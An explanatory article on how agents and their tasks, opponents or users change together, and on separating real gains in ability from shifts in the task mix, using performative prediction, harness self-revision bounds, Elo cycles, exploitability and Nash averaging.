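# Co-evolution of agents and their environments, and the measurement of progress

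## What it means for an agent and its tasks to change together

In co-evolution, an agent and its opponents, tasks or environment change in response to each other. The word comes from biology, where a predator and its prey adapt to each other over generations. Researchers in artificial intelligence use it for programs that learn by playing against other learning programs, and for training systems that produce harder exercises as the learner improves. Something similar happens when users ask more of an AI product because it has got better. In all these settings it is hard to tell whether the agent has improved, because the usual evidence is a rising score, which depends on the tasks as well as on the agent.

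### Agents, tasks and scores

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) narrows the term to an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. Most such agents today consist of a language model and a harness, meaning the prompts, code, tools and control logic around the model. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines a change to either part as a change to the agent, so an agent can get better while its language model stays the same.

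The environment is everything outside the agent that it acts on and gets feedback from. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formal definition, in which an environment has a set of possible states, a set of actions, a rule for how likely each next state is after each action, a reward, and observations that reveal only part of the state. For an agent that repairs software, the state is the whole codebase and the machine it runs on. The observations are the files the agent opens and the error messages it receives, the actions are edits and commands, and the reward might be 1 if the tests pass at the end and 0 if they fail.

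A task is one job of this sort, together with some way of checking the result. The task distribution is the kinds of task an agent meets and how often it meets each. An agent's score is then its average success, with each kind of task counting in proportion to its frequency:

J(A) = Σ D(t) × V(A, t)

Here V(A, t) is the success rate of agent A on tasks of kind t, and it is the only term that describes the agent's ability. D(t) is the share of such tasks in the mix, and the sum runs over all kinds of task.

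A benchmark is a fixed list of tasks with a marking scheme. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes a generic set-up in which an agent works through N tasks, a verifier marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and the share of successes is the main result. Because the list stays the same whatever the agent does, it is a fair way to compare two agents on those N tasks, but people usually also want to know how an agent will do in use. For that, they have to assume that future tasks will come from the same distribution as the list, each independent of the others and of anything the agent has done. Statisticians call such tasks independent and identically distributed, or "i.i.d."

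If the assumption holds, a benchmark measures an agent's success rate well. With five hundred tasks, a measured rate of 60% has a standard error of about two percentage points, and more tasks reduce it further. If the tasks the agent meets in use change in response to it, there is a second error that more testing on the old tasks will not reduce.

### Four ways in which tasks react

An agent can change its own inputs. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a news recommender judged by how accurately it predicts clicks. The system can score better if it gets better at predicting or if its users become easier to predict. For instance, inflammatory stories may attract readers with extreme views and drive away moderate ones, which raises the system's accuracy on the readers who remain. Alternatively, the readers may stay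 the same while their interests change. Auto-induced distributional shift is any change in a system's inputs caused by the system's own behaviour. Steering is the narrower case in which a system scores better, whether or not anyone intends it, by changing the data or tasks rather than by learning to handle the existing ones.

A chess program that trains against a copy of itself meets a stronger opponent each time it improves. Zong and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in safety research on language models, where an attacker model writes prompts meant to trick a defender model into breaking its rules, while the defender learns to refuse them. The defender's refusal rate is hard to interpret on its own. It may stay level because both models have improved, or rise because the attacker has started repeating a few tricks, a failure that some of these training methods try to prevent.

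A generator can adapt the tasks to the learner's current level. Li and colleagues explain that this helps because, with a fixed training set, tasks that are too hard make training unstable and tasks that are too easy soon teach the learner nothing. Some generators aim for a particular success rate, and others turn the agent's failed attempts into new exercises. Zong and colleagues count the generator as part of the environment even when it is itself an AI agent, because it does not compete or cooperate with the learner inside the task. Adapting the tasks can make the training score useless as a measure of progress. For example, if a generator keeps finding tasks that the agent solves half the time, the agent's score will stay near 50% whether it learns a great deal or nothing.

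Finally, people can change the tasks they give an agent. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's own researchers have become more likely to delegate higher-level and longer tasks to coding agents. In January 2026 they used the agents mainly to write research and infrastructure code. By August, they were also using them noticeably more for technical help and for monitoring experiments. Such changes also complicate Anthropic's measurement of how long its coding agent, Claude Code, works before it stops. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches (the 99.9th percentile) rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. Faster models would shorten these stretches, more ambitious requests would lengthen them, and the user base was also growing rapidly. Anthropic acknowledges that it can measure only the combined effect.

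People also adjust in the other direction. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) examines users' posts about OpenClaw, a widely used agent framework. When the agent failed repeatedly, users switched to another model, moved it to another machine, or gave it a less ambitious task, and they rarely abandoned it. One user who had helped others fix their configurations observed that the surviving set-ups were those whose owners could explain in a sentence what the agent did. Such posts can't be used to measure how much the mix of tasks changed, but they make it plausible that an unreliable agent ends up with easier work and its success rate recovers.

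Not all of this is strictly co-evolution. Zong and colleagues require at least two parts of a system to change, with each putting pressure on the other. A recommender that changes its audience through what it shows, but is never updated itself, does not meet this requirement. Its score still changes for reasons unrelated to its ability, so the measurement problem extends somewhat beyond co-evolution.

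### An example with two kinds of task

Suppose an agent solves 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones. On an even mix, it scores 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 30 = 60%. If the mix gradually shifts to 80% easy tasks while the agent stays the same, its score rises 18 points to 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30 = 78%, even though it is no more capable.

Now suppose the mix is even again and a better agent replaces the original, solving 95% of easy tasks and 45% of hard ones. Its users notice the difference and start bringing it their difficult problems, until 80% of its tasks are hard. It now scores 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 45 = 55%, though it would have scored 70% on the even mix. A manager who looks only at the overall success rate sees a fall from 60% to 55% and might well undo the upgrade.

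| Mix of tasks | First agent (90% easy, 30% hard) | Better agent (95% easy, 45% hard) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% easy, 20% hard | 78% | 85% |
| Half easy, half hard | 60% | 70% |
| 20% easy, 80% hard | 42% | 55% |

The better agent is ahead in every row, by 7, 10 or 13 points. Comparing across rows is misleading, and a record over time involves this comparison when the mix of tasks has changed. The manager's 5-point fall combines a 10-point gain on the old mix with a 15-point loss because the work got harder.

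The table also shows that the size of the improvement depends on the mix of tasks, even in a fair comparison. The new agent gained 5 points on easy tasks and 15 on hard ones, so its lead grows with the share of hard tasks. It is ahead on every mix only because it is better at both kinds of task. An agent that solved 80% of easy tasks and 45% of hard ones would beat the first agent on the even mix (62.5% against 60%) but lose to it on the mostly easy one (73% against 78%).

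Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) formalize this distinction in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*. An operator can score the current agent and its proposed replacement on the tasks the current agent receives, which gives +10 points in the example, or score each on the tasks it would receive once its users had adjusted, which gives −5. The +10 is the better measure of ability, but the −5 is what will appear in the operator's records. Before the switch, the operator can sample tasks only for the +10 comparison, because the replacement's own mix of tasks does not exist until the replacement is deployed.

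One can guard against this by reporting success separately for each level of difficulty. OpenAI does this, sorting tasks by the time a person would probably need for them, and found that success rates generally rose between January and July 2026 in several of these classes. In the example, one would publish the rises from 90% to 95% and from 30% to 45%, and omit the overall figure. This helps a good deal, but it relies on the mix of tasks within each class staying the same. If harder tasks gradually make up more of the "four to eight hours" class, the same problem recurs within that class.

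### Running to stay in place

The better agent's mix could also have settled at 30% easy and 70% hard. Its score would then be 0.3 × 95 + 0.7 × 45 = 60%, the same as the first agent's on the even mix, so the improvement would not appear in the overall score.

Biologists see a similar pattern in species that evolve against one another. In 1973 Leigh Van Valen noticed that groups of species in the fossil record seemed to die out at a roughly constant rate, however long they had survived. He explained this with a hypothesis named after the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, who tells Alice that it takes all the running you can do to keep in the same place. Under the hypothesis, as he stated it in *Energy and Evolution* (1976), any change in one species' fitness comes with an equal and opposite net change in the fitness of all the species that interact with it. For artificial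 agents, the Red Queen effect means that scores against current opponents stay flat or fall even though both sides improve, because each side makes the other's task harder.

The effect is easy to invoke too freely, because scores also stay flat when neither side is improving or when two opponents cycle through the same strategies. Claiming progress despite flat scores requires further evidence, such as a cross-time test, which pits agents from one date against opponents or tasks from other dates.

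### When changing the tasks is the purpose

A change in the tasks is not always a fault. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a system that warns drivers of an imminent collision. If it works well, the driver brakes and the predicted crash does not happen. A perfect alarm with attentive drivers would therefore score zero on the share of its warnings that are followed by a crash, even though its drivers would have far fewer collisions than similar drivers without the alarm.

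Krueger and colleagues judge a change by whether it fits the system's goal. The alarm changes its own data in a way that fits its goal of reducing collisions. The recommender was meant to predict the interests of its existing readers, so changing its readership departs from its goal. This test works when someone has stated the goal precisely enough, but often nobody has. A company that sells coding agents may be delighted that customers bring harder problems and still want to know whether this month's version is better than last month's. The success rate could fall because the problems are harder, even if the new version is better.

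So evaluators usually need to ask what they can infer about the agent's ability from a particular score and how it was obtained, as well as whether the tasks changed.

The evidence begins with theory, which sets out what researchers could infer if they knew how the tasks respond. Simulated evolution and game-playing programs provide long records from which researchers can bring back old opponents. Controlled experiments on small learners test directly whether the learners make their own tasks easier. Other evidence comes from generated environments, language-model agents that write their own exercises, test suites that their maintainers renew, and records of deployed systems, where researchers have the least control over which tasks come in.

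## Theory: separating greater ability from easier tasks

When the tasks depend on the agent, the agent affects its own score in two ways. If D_A(t) is the share of tasks of kind t that agent A meets once it is in use, the score becomes

J(A) = Σ D_A(t) × V(A, t)

An update can raise J by improving the success rates V or by moving the mix D_A towards tasks the agent already handles well. Researchers first worked out how to separate these effects for predictive models, where the problem is simpler, and the same reasoning applies to agents that modify themselves.

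### Predictions that change what they predict

A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the applicant a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, call predictions performative when they influence their own target like this. Their framework adds one ingredient to ordinary statistics, a map D(θ). Here θ stands for the settings of a model, and D(θ) is the distribution of data that comes about once someone deploys the model with those settings. The performative risk of the model is its average loss, or error, on that data:

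PR(θ) = average of loss(z; θ) over data z from D(θ)

Lower values are better, unlike with a success rate. The map also ignores earlier deployments. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that the environment reacts to each model as if it were the first one deployed, which is a strong simplification when users remember last month's version.

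A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on the data that this model brings about, so retraining on those data returns the same model. In general, neither property implies the other.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin. Before each toss, a forecaster sees a feature X, either +1 or −1, and announces that the probability of heads is 1/2 + θX. The true probability is 1/2 + μX + εθX, where μ is the coin's own bias and ε is how strongly the forecast influences the toss. The loss is the squared difference between forecast and outcome. A forecaster who ignored this influence would choose θ = μ. The stable choice is θ = μ/(1 − ε), and the optimal one is θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

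Suppose μ and ε are both 0.2, and consider the tosses with X = +1. The stable forecaster announces a 75% chance of heads, and the coin lands heads 75% of the time. The optimal forecaster announces 83%, but the coin lands heads only 77% of the time. Its forecast is systematically too high, yet its average loss is 0.183, compared with 0.1875 for the stable forecaster. The loss is lower because the exaggerated forecast makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

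Retraining from θ = 0.2 gives 0.24, then 0.248, and converges to the stable forecaster at 0.25. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to the model, relative to how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. They also show by counterexample that convergence can fail if any one of their conditions is not met. In one example with an abrupt response, the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least 1/2, and 1 if it is lower. Retraining then produces forecasts that alternate between 1 and 0 forever, because each new model fits the latest data perfectly but is completely wrong once deployed.

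An operator can test for stability by collecting data under the current model and checking whether any other model fits the data better. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, compare stable models to echo chambers because the available data never contradict them. Optimality is much harder to establish because it depends on the data that every other model would have produced. A model can therefore look optimal given all the evidence its operator has, even though a better one exists.

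### Learning and steering

Let R(φ, θ) be the loss of model θ on the data that model φ brings about. The performative risk of θ is then R(θ, θ). Adding and subtracting R(φ, θ) gives

PR(θ) = R(φ, θ) + [R(θ, θ) − R(φ, θ)]

*Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) uses this identity to separate learning from steering. Here φ is the model in use and θ is its replacement. Learning reduces R(φ, θ), the replacement's loss on existing data. Steering reduces the bracketed term, which is the change in the replacement's loss when only the data change. A negative value means that the new data are easier for the replacement.

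The identity holds for any two models, however the data respond, so nothing about the world follows from it alone, but it does show what to measure. An operator can measure R(φ, θ) before deployment by scoring the replacement on existing data, and R(θ, θ) afterwards by scoring it on new data. The difference is the effect of the change in the data, which will include changes with other causes, such as a recession in the bank example.

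In the coin example, the optimal forecaster does worse than the stable one on the stable forecaster's data, with a loss of 0.194 against 0.1875. Its influence on the coin then reduces its loss to 0.183, so steering accounts for the whole improvement. This holds whenever a model has a lower performative risk than a stable one, because by definition no model has a lower loss on the stable model's own data.

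Hardt and colleagues connect the two terms to ways of building a product. A video platform that trains its recommender on past viewing data optimizes the first term. One that chooses between versions by live experiment optimizes the total, and may select a version that makes people more predictable, even if nobody at the company intended this. Such a version might, for example, reward creators for making similar videos, which makes their audiences easier to predict.

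How the change in score divides between the two terms depends on which data serve as the reference. In the earlier example, the better agent gained 10 points on the old mix of easy and hard tasks, then lost 15 because its users brought harder work. Comparing the agents on the new mix instead gives a 13-point gain from the better agent and an 18-point loss from the harder tasks. Both accounts add up to −5. When an agent's lead varies with difficulty, no single figure is correct for how much of the change in score came from ability. Using the current model's data has the practical advantage that they exist before the switch.

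### A limit on what steering can gain

A firm can only steer to the extent that its choices change other people's behaviour. Hardt and colleagues call this capacity performative power and define it as

P = maximum over actions f of (1/N) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

The sum runs over N people. Here z(u) is person u's current data, z_f(u) is what the data would be if the firm took action f, dist is a chosen measure of distance, and E denotes the expected value. Studying P does not require knowing the firm's aims or the boundaries of its market. Because P is a maximum, the measured effect of any single action is a lower bound on it.

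Let θ_SL be the model that fits existing data best, θ_PO the performatively optimal model, and L the most that the loss can change per unit of distance in the data. Hardt and colleagues prove that

PR(θ_SL) ≤ PR(θ_PO) + 4 × L × P

The factor of four arises because the proof uses a bound of 2LP twice, once for θ_SL and once for θ_PO. Each model leaves the data within an average distance P of their present state, so the data under any two models are within 2P of each other. Moving from existing data to a model's own data therefore changes its loss by at most 2LP.

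For example, if the distance is 1 when a person's data change at all and 0 otherwise, and losses run from 0 to 1, then L is at most 1. If no available action would change the data of more than 2% of people, the optimal model can beat ordinary training by at most 0.08. The result is most informative when power is low. A high P leaves room for steering but is not evidence that any took place.

Hardt and colleagues also study the sources of this power in a model where people alter their features to obtain a favourable decision. A monopolist's power is limited by how much more its service is worth than the alternatives, and is greatest when the firm can tailor decisions to each person. In a simplified case with one feature and a cut-off rule, two firms offering perfect substitutes have no power in equilibrium. This result may not carry over to AI agents, because competition makes it easier for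 customers to take their hard problems elsewhere, which could also change a firm's mix of tasks.

### Agents that rewrite themselves

Cai and colleagues study agents that revise their own harness in response to failures, while the underlying language model stays fixed. A validation rule decides whether to adopt each revision. Their main guarantees assume that the mix of tasks is the same whichever agent is in use, but an appendix drops this assumption and lets each agent have its own mix, the one that prevails once its users have settled down. With A as the current agent and B as the candidate, the two comparisons behind the +10 and the −5 become:

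Gain on the current agent's tasks = Σ D_A(t) × [V(B, t) − V(A, t)]

Gain with each agent on its own tasks = Σ D_B(t) × V(B, t) − Σ D_A(t) × V(A, t)

Subtracting the first from the second leaves Σ [D_B(t) − D_A(t)] × V(B, t). This is the steering term with its sign reversed, because it uses success instead of loss. Since success rates lie between 0 and 1, its absolute value can't exceed the total-variation distance between the two mixes, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in task shares. Moving from an even mix to an 80:20 mix changes each share by 0.3, so the distance is half of 0.6, or 0.3.

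Both cases from the earlier example fit these definitions. We can treat the unchanged agent as an update by supposing that it gained a friendlier interface, which attracts easy requests without affecting what the agent can do.

| | Same ability, mix moves to 80% easy | Better agent, mix moves to 80% hard |
|---|---|---|
| Gain on the current agent's tasks | 0 | +10 |
| Gain with each agent on its own tasks | +18 | −5 |
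| Total-variation distance | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Range the bound allows for the gain on own tasks | −30 to +30 | −20 to +40 |

The bound guarantees only that the better agent's score will not fall by more than 20 points, so an operator who insisted on a guaranteed rise would reject that agent. The distance is the same in both columns because it measures how much the mix of tasks changed, not whether the tasks became easier or harder.

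Much of the slack comes from a worst-case assumption that the agent always solves the tasks that disappear and never solves the ones that replace them. The proof by Cai and colleagues contains a sharper version, which multiplies the distance by the gap between the agent's best and worst success rates. For the better agent the gap is 95 − 45 = 50 points, so the shift can lower its success rate by at most 0.3 × 50 = 15 points and the guarantee becomes −5, which is the actual change. For the unchanged agent the gap is 60 points, so the maximum effect is 18 points, which is also the actual effect. The figures match exactly only because there are two kinds of task. The sharper version also requires knowing the agent's success rate on every kind of task that might arrive, and users who trust an agent more may bring it problems that nobody has tested it on.

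Even the crude bound guarantees a higher score whenever the gain on current tasks exceeds the distance the task mix moves. For example, a 10-point gain ensures a higher score if less than a tenth of the mix moves. The bound also helps interpret past scores. If the mix has moved by 0.3, the score could have risen by up to 30 points without any improvement on the old tasks, but a larger rise must include some improvement on them.

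This use requires an estimate of the distance between the two task mixes. Cai and colleagues estimate it by sorting tasks into classes and comparing how often each class occurs in each mix. With two classes and 1,000 tasks sampled from each mix, their formula includes an error allowance of about 0.13 at 95% confidence. They then add a second allowance, equal to the largest difference in success rate between tasks of the same class. Broader classes make the frequencies easier to estimate but increase this second allowance.

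### Before and after adoption

An operator cannot use any of this to predict how much the mix of tasks will change. Since D_B does not exist until someone adopts B, more testing beforehand only improves the estimate of the gain on the current agent's tasks. To guarantee a gain on D_B, the operator needs a limit on the users' response before the switch, and Cai and colleagues note that tasks collected afterwards come too late for this. Past updates might suggest a limit, assuming users react to the next one in much the same way.

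The difficulty accumulates over a series of updates. For each adopted update, the validation rule computes a guaranteed gain on the tasks of the time. Cai and colleagues show that, with high probability,

final score − initial score ≥ sum of guaranteed gains − sum of drifts

Here drift is the total-variation distance between the mix at one step and the mix at the next. It includes both the users' response to an update and changes that would have happened anyway, so drift can occur even at steps where the operator adopts no update.

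An example shows why the theorem has to subtract drift. Suppose one agent solves 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, and another solves 80% and 45%. On an even mix the second agent scores 2.5 points more, so the operator adopts it. The mix then moves to 80% easy tasks, where the original agent is ahead by 5 points, and the operator switches back. Finally the mix returns to even. Each update improved the score on the mix at the time, by 7.5 points in total, yet the operator ends up with the original agent and the original score. The theorem subtracts a drift of 0.3, or 30 points, twice, and so guarantees only that the score has not fallen by more than 52.5 points. This bound is true but very weak, because the theorem adds up every movement in the mix, even when one reverses another.

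The operator also needs fresh reference data after each adoption. The old records show which tasks the previous agent failed, and the rule for judging the next candidate gives those tasks special weight. In the example with the better agent, the original agent fails 40 of every 100 tasks, including 5 easy ones. The better agent, on its own mix, fails 45 of every 100, including only 1 easy one. The old records would therefore give easy tasks an eighth of the weight, although easy tasks now account for only 1 in 45 failures. The old records also helped to select the current agent, so they are no longer independent evidence about it. After rejecting a candidate, the operator may keep using the same records if they still meet the sampling conditions.

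Such guarantees are hard to obtain even when the tasks stay the same. The basic validation rule counts every change on previously solved tasks, even improvements, as a possible loss. With perfect measurement, it would certify only 1 point of the better agent's 10-point gain on the even mix. A rule that measures losses separately would certify 5.5 points.

Sampling error reduces the guarantees further, so a failure to certify progress is weak evidence that there was none. Cai and colleagues generated 288 harness modifications for an agent that solves data-science programming problems, and judged them on 48 validation tasks in each of four settings. Only two passed. Repeated runs on separate tasks suggested that between 26% and 39% of the modifications, depending on how the agent produced them, met the target for improvement and retention, though these estimates have wide margins of error.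 One rejected candidate had an estimated gain of 14.6 points from previously failed tasks, but its lower confidence limit was 3.8, below the target of 5. Later runs on the separate tasks supported an overall gain of at least 5.6 points.

### Changing a population and learning from it

An operator who wants to know how users will respond to a new version could release it to some of them first. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) analyse this kind of situation for predictive models in *Performative Learning Theory*. In one of their examples, a company tests a route-planning app on drivers in San Francisco before releasing it across the Bay Area. The test drivers change their routes in response to the predictions, and the company retrains the model on the resulting data. After the general release, the other drivers react too.

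Rodemann and colleagues derive upper limits on how much worse the model can do in the wider population than the best available model would. These limits grow with m/n, where n is the size of the sample and m is the largest number of people in it who react in any round. Collecting more data removes the ordinary sampling error, but the part of the limits due to reactions vanishes only if the reacting share shrinks towards zero. If the data respond strongly enough to the model, the limits grow exponentially with the number of retraining rounds. They describe this as a trade-off between changing a population and learning from it.

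They illustrate the size of the effect with German employment records. Of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816, or about 3%, had at least one recorded characteristic that changed within 14 days. They treat these changes as reactions to a model that assigns job training. They then calculate with 95% confidence that the model's error in the population exceeds its error in the sample by at most 0.30, of which 0.29 is due to the reactions. The error is logarithmic loss, on which always predicting 50% scores 0.69, so even a 3% response allows for a large gap between the two errors. Records of actual predictions were not available, so the calculation illustrates the formula without measuring a real system's performance.

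The trade-off also concerns guarantees, and actual errors may be much smaller. Some of the limits come from a worst case in which the sample confirms the predictions while the population does the opposite, as if San Francisco drivers followed the app's advice and everyone else defied it. For the best guarantee, Rodemann and colleagues recommend keeping the model fitted before anyone reacted and using the later samples only to estimate how many people will react. This would be poor advice for the coin, because the same coin responds in the same way every time and retraining reduces the loss from 0.194 to 0.1875. The recommendation suits an operator who has little idea whether the wider population will behave like the sample.

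Their method of estimating the response could still provide part of what Cai and colleagues need. If at most 3% of tasks change when a new agent arrives, the total-variation distance is at most 0.03, and a gain of more than three points on current tasks guarantees a higher score. A trial release could justify the 3% figure only if the trial users resembled the rest and had had time to adjust. People who volunteer to test new versions may already bring unusually hard problems, so their response could be a poor guide to everyone else's.

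## Theory: what a win against a changing opponent can show

An opponent is also a task. If t is another agent, V(A, t) is how often A beats it, and the formula for the score still applies. In the examples so far, every agent found the same tasks harder, but agents can differ in which opponents they find harder. The opponent that one agent finds easiest may be one that another agent always loses to. Even a long run of wins over the current opponent is therefore weaker evidence of ability than it seems.

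### Superiority that runs in a circle

A relation is intransitive if A beats B and B beats C, yet C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. Cartlidge (2004), in *Rules of Engagement*, describes a biological example, the competition for mates among male side-blotched lizards. Blue-throated males guard their mates, which keeps out the yellow-throated males that mate by stealth. Orange-throated males overpower the blue ones but lose matings in their large territories to the yellow ones. Over six years, biologists saw the shares of the three types rise and fall.

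With relations like these, a single match can't show which of two agents is better. Miconi (2007), in *The Road to Everywhere*, imagines an agent that beats every opponent except one, which loses to everyone else. Judged by their match alone, the agent that loses to everyone else would be the better one. Miconi concludes that a comparison needs a common set of opponents and a rule for combining the results, such as the average score.

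### Local, historical and global progress

Miconi distinguishes three kinds of progress. In each, the new agent must do better than its predecessor against the same set of opponents. That set is the current opponents for local progress, all the opponents that the run has produced so far for historical progress, and all possible opponents for global progress. Natural selection, and most training methods modelled on it, directly reward only local progress.

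Local progress can occur without historical progress. Suppose the current opponents all play scissors, and an agent that plays rock replaces one that played paper. The new agent beats opponents that the old one lost to. But if the earlier opponents were split equally among rock, paper and scissors players, both agents would win a third of their games against them, lose a third and draw a third.

Nor does historical progress guarantee global progress. Suppose there are ten possible opponents and the run has met only three of them:

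| | Wins against the 3 opponents met | Wins against the 7 never met | Wins against all 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predecessor | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| New agent | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The new agent beats every opponent on record, which its predecessor did not, but it is much worse overall. Miconi describes a similar result from an experiment by Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano with simulated predators and prey, in which some populations also had to face an archive of past champions. The archive made them better at beating their own ancestors, but in some settings they lost to populations that had evolved without it. As an archive grows, new opponents make up a shrinking share of the test, so selection increasingly favours agents suited to one particular history.

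Miconi accepts that a run will eventually meet every kind of opponent, and that historical and global progress then coincide, but points out that this may require searching most of the space of possible strategies. In *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, Miconi and Channon warn that until then, records from one run can't establish overall superiority. They recommend matches between agents from separate runs, which at least test each agent against opponents it hasn't adapted to.

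### A rating that rises without improvement

Chess players and AI developers often summarize results with Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the system predicts that

A's expected score against B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A player who is 400 points ahead should score 1/(1 + 0.1), or 10 out of 11.

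Suppose a training run produces a champion that plays rock, then one that plays paper, then one that plays scissors, and keeps repeating this cycle. The games are noisy, so each champion beats its predecessor in only 10 of 11 games. If the developers rate each champion only from its match with the previous one, the rating rises 400 points a step. After nine steps the champion plays rock again, but is rated 3,600 points higher than the first. The formula predicts that it would lose to the first champion about once in a billion games, although the two play the same strategy and would each win half their games.

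Matches between all three strategies would expose the error. Each strategy wins 10 of 11 games against one rival and 1 of 11 against the other, so all three would get the same rating. Equal ratings match each strategy's average result, but a single number per player cannot represent a cycle, so the ratings predict an even contest in every match when the true odds are always ten to one.

### The best possible opponent

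Exploitability is how much the best possible opponent could win against a strategy, so it does not depend on which opponents are in the pool. In rock-paper-scissors without noise, a win scores +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. A player who always chooses rock has an exploitability of 1, because an opponent can always choose paper. If the player mixes rock and paper equally, the best reply is still paper, which wins half the games and draws the rest, so the exploitability is 0.5. Against an even mixture of all three, every reply averages 0, so the exploitability is 0.

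The cycling champions make no progress on this measure. In the noisy game, the best reply wins 10 of 11 games and loses 1, which gives an exploitability of 9/11, or about 0.82, at each of the nine steps.

Zero exploitability guarantees only an agent's worst-case result, so the agent may still win very little. In rock-paper-scissors, playing each move at random with equal probability has zero exploitability, but it only breaks even on average against an opponent that always plays rock, while paper would win every game. Calculating exploitability also requires the best reply to the agent, which nobody can find exactly in a game as large as chess. Researchers can instead search for a strong reply, whose winnings give a lower bound on exploitability. Failing to find one is only weak evidence that the agent is hard to exploit.

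### Splitting a game into strength and cycles

David Balduzzi and colleagues, in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018), show how to divide a table of match results into a part that ratings can explain and a part that they can't. They first convert each win rate into log-odds. On the Elo scale, odds of ten to one become an advantage of 400 points. An agent's rating is its average advantage over all agents in the pool, counting its advantage over itself as zero. The difference between two agents' ratings is the transitive part of one's advantage over the other, and the rest is the cyclic part.

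Suppose A has an advantage of 400 points over B, B has 400 over C, and C has 100 over A. The average advantages are +100 for A, 0 for B and −100 for C.

| Match | Measured advantage | Difference in ratings | Cyclic remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 400 | 100 | 300 |
| B over C | 400 | 100 | 300 |
| A over C | −100 | 200 | −300 |

Based on the ratings alone, A should beat C in 76% of games, but C wins 64% of them. The remainders form a perfect cycle of 300 points, which is larger than any of the rating differences and suggests that the ranking is unreliable.

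*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi et al., 2019) proves that a similar split exists for a broad class of two-player games, including games with infinitely many strategies. If the cyclic part is zero, an agent that beats the current champion also does better than the champion against every other opponent, so local progress implies global progress. If the transitive part is zero, all agents have the same average result, so no individual strength exists to improve. The paper suggests judging whole populations of strategies in such games. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a population that contains all three moves can beat any pure strategy.

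Another drawback of averages over a pool is that they depend on which agents are in it. Adding a second rock player to the noisy game raises paper's win rate against the others to 64% and lowers scissors' to 36%, though no agent has learned anything. Balduzzi and colleagues propose Nash averaging as a remedy. It is based on an imagined game in which two people each pick an agent from the pool and let the agents play. The solution is a set of weights on the agents such that no pick has an advantage against the weighted mixture. If several sets of weights qualify, the method uses the most even one. An agent's rating is its average advantage over the mixture. With two rock players, paper and scissors each get a third of the weight, the rock players get a sixth each, and all four agents get the same rating.

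Nash averaging also ties A, B and C in the table above, with weights of 4/9, 1/9 and 4/9. This seems right if the opponent can choose whom to send, but someone who expects to meet the three equally often may still prefer A. The method gives no weight to opponents outside the equilibrium mixture, so it ignores how thoroughly an agent beats weak players. It also can't account for strong opponents missing from the pool.

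How much this matters depends on how common cycles are in real games. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020), Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues claim that cycles are most common among players of middling strength. The top's height stands for strength, and its width for the variety of strategies that beat one another in cycles, so it is narrow at the bottom, wide in the middle and narrow again near perfect play. They found this shape in samples of strategies for several board games, such as tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, and in a collection of agents for the video game StarCraft II. Rock-paper-scissors does not fit, because it has hardly any transitive part.

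They also give a theoretical reason to expect long cycles. If players can signal to each other through their early moves, one can construct strategies that recognize certain opponents and deliberately lose to them. For Go, this yields a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. Few people would ever play such strategies, so proving that the cycle exists doesn't show that a training run will encounter it. The evidence from samples is also limited, because ordinary training and search may miss unusual strategies. Trained adversaries have since beaten Go programs that play far above human level, so even very strong programs can be some way from the narrow tip.

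### Deciding what counts as a solution

The measures above can give conflicting results on whether a change is an improvement. Sevan Ficici addresses this with the solution concept, a rule that sorts candidates into solutions and non-solutions. In *Coevolutionary Principles* (2012), Elena Popovici and colleagues include this rule in the definition of a problem, along with the candidates and the tests they face.

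Three such rules are common. The first selects the candidate with the highest average score. The second selects every candidate that no other candidate Pareto-dominates. One candidate Pareto-dominates another if it does at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one. The third requires a Nash equilibrium, which in rock-paper-scissors means zero exploitability.

Suppose that 60% of opponents play rock, 20% paper and 20% scissors, and an agent that always played paper switches to the even mixture.

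| | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors | Average | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always paper | +1 | 0 | −1 | +0.4 | 1 |
| Even mixture | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent has got worse by average score, but it has gone from a non-solution to a solution by the Nash rule. Pareto dominance does not rank either version above the other, because each scores higher than the other against at least one opponent. More data would not make these criteria agree. A company whose coding agent serves ordinary customers probably cares about the average, while one that defends a model against attackers has good reason to care about the worst case, since attackers can look for it.

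The choice of solution concept also affects whether the results recorded during a search are a reliable guide to progress. Ficici calls a solution concept monotonic if, in Miconi's terms, historical progress under it implies global progress. The search then never needs to return to a champion it has replaced. Ranking candidates by average score is not monotonic. Suppose candidate A passes tests 1, 4, 5 and 6, and candidate B passes tests 2 and 3. A leads after one test, B after three, and A again after six, even though the search has kept every result.

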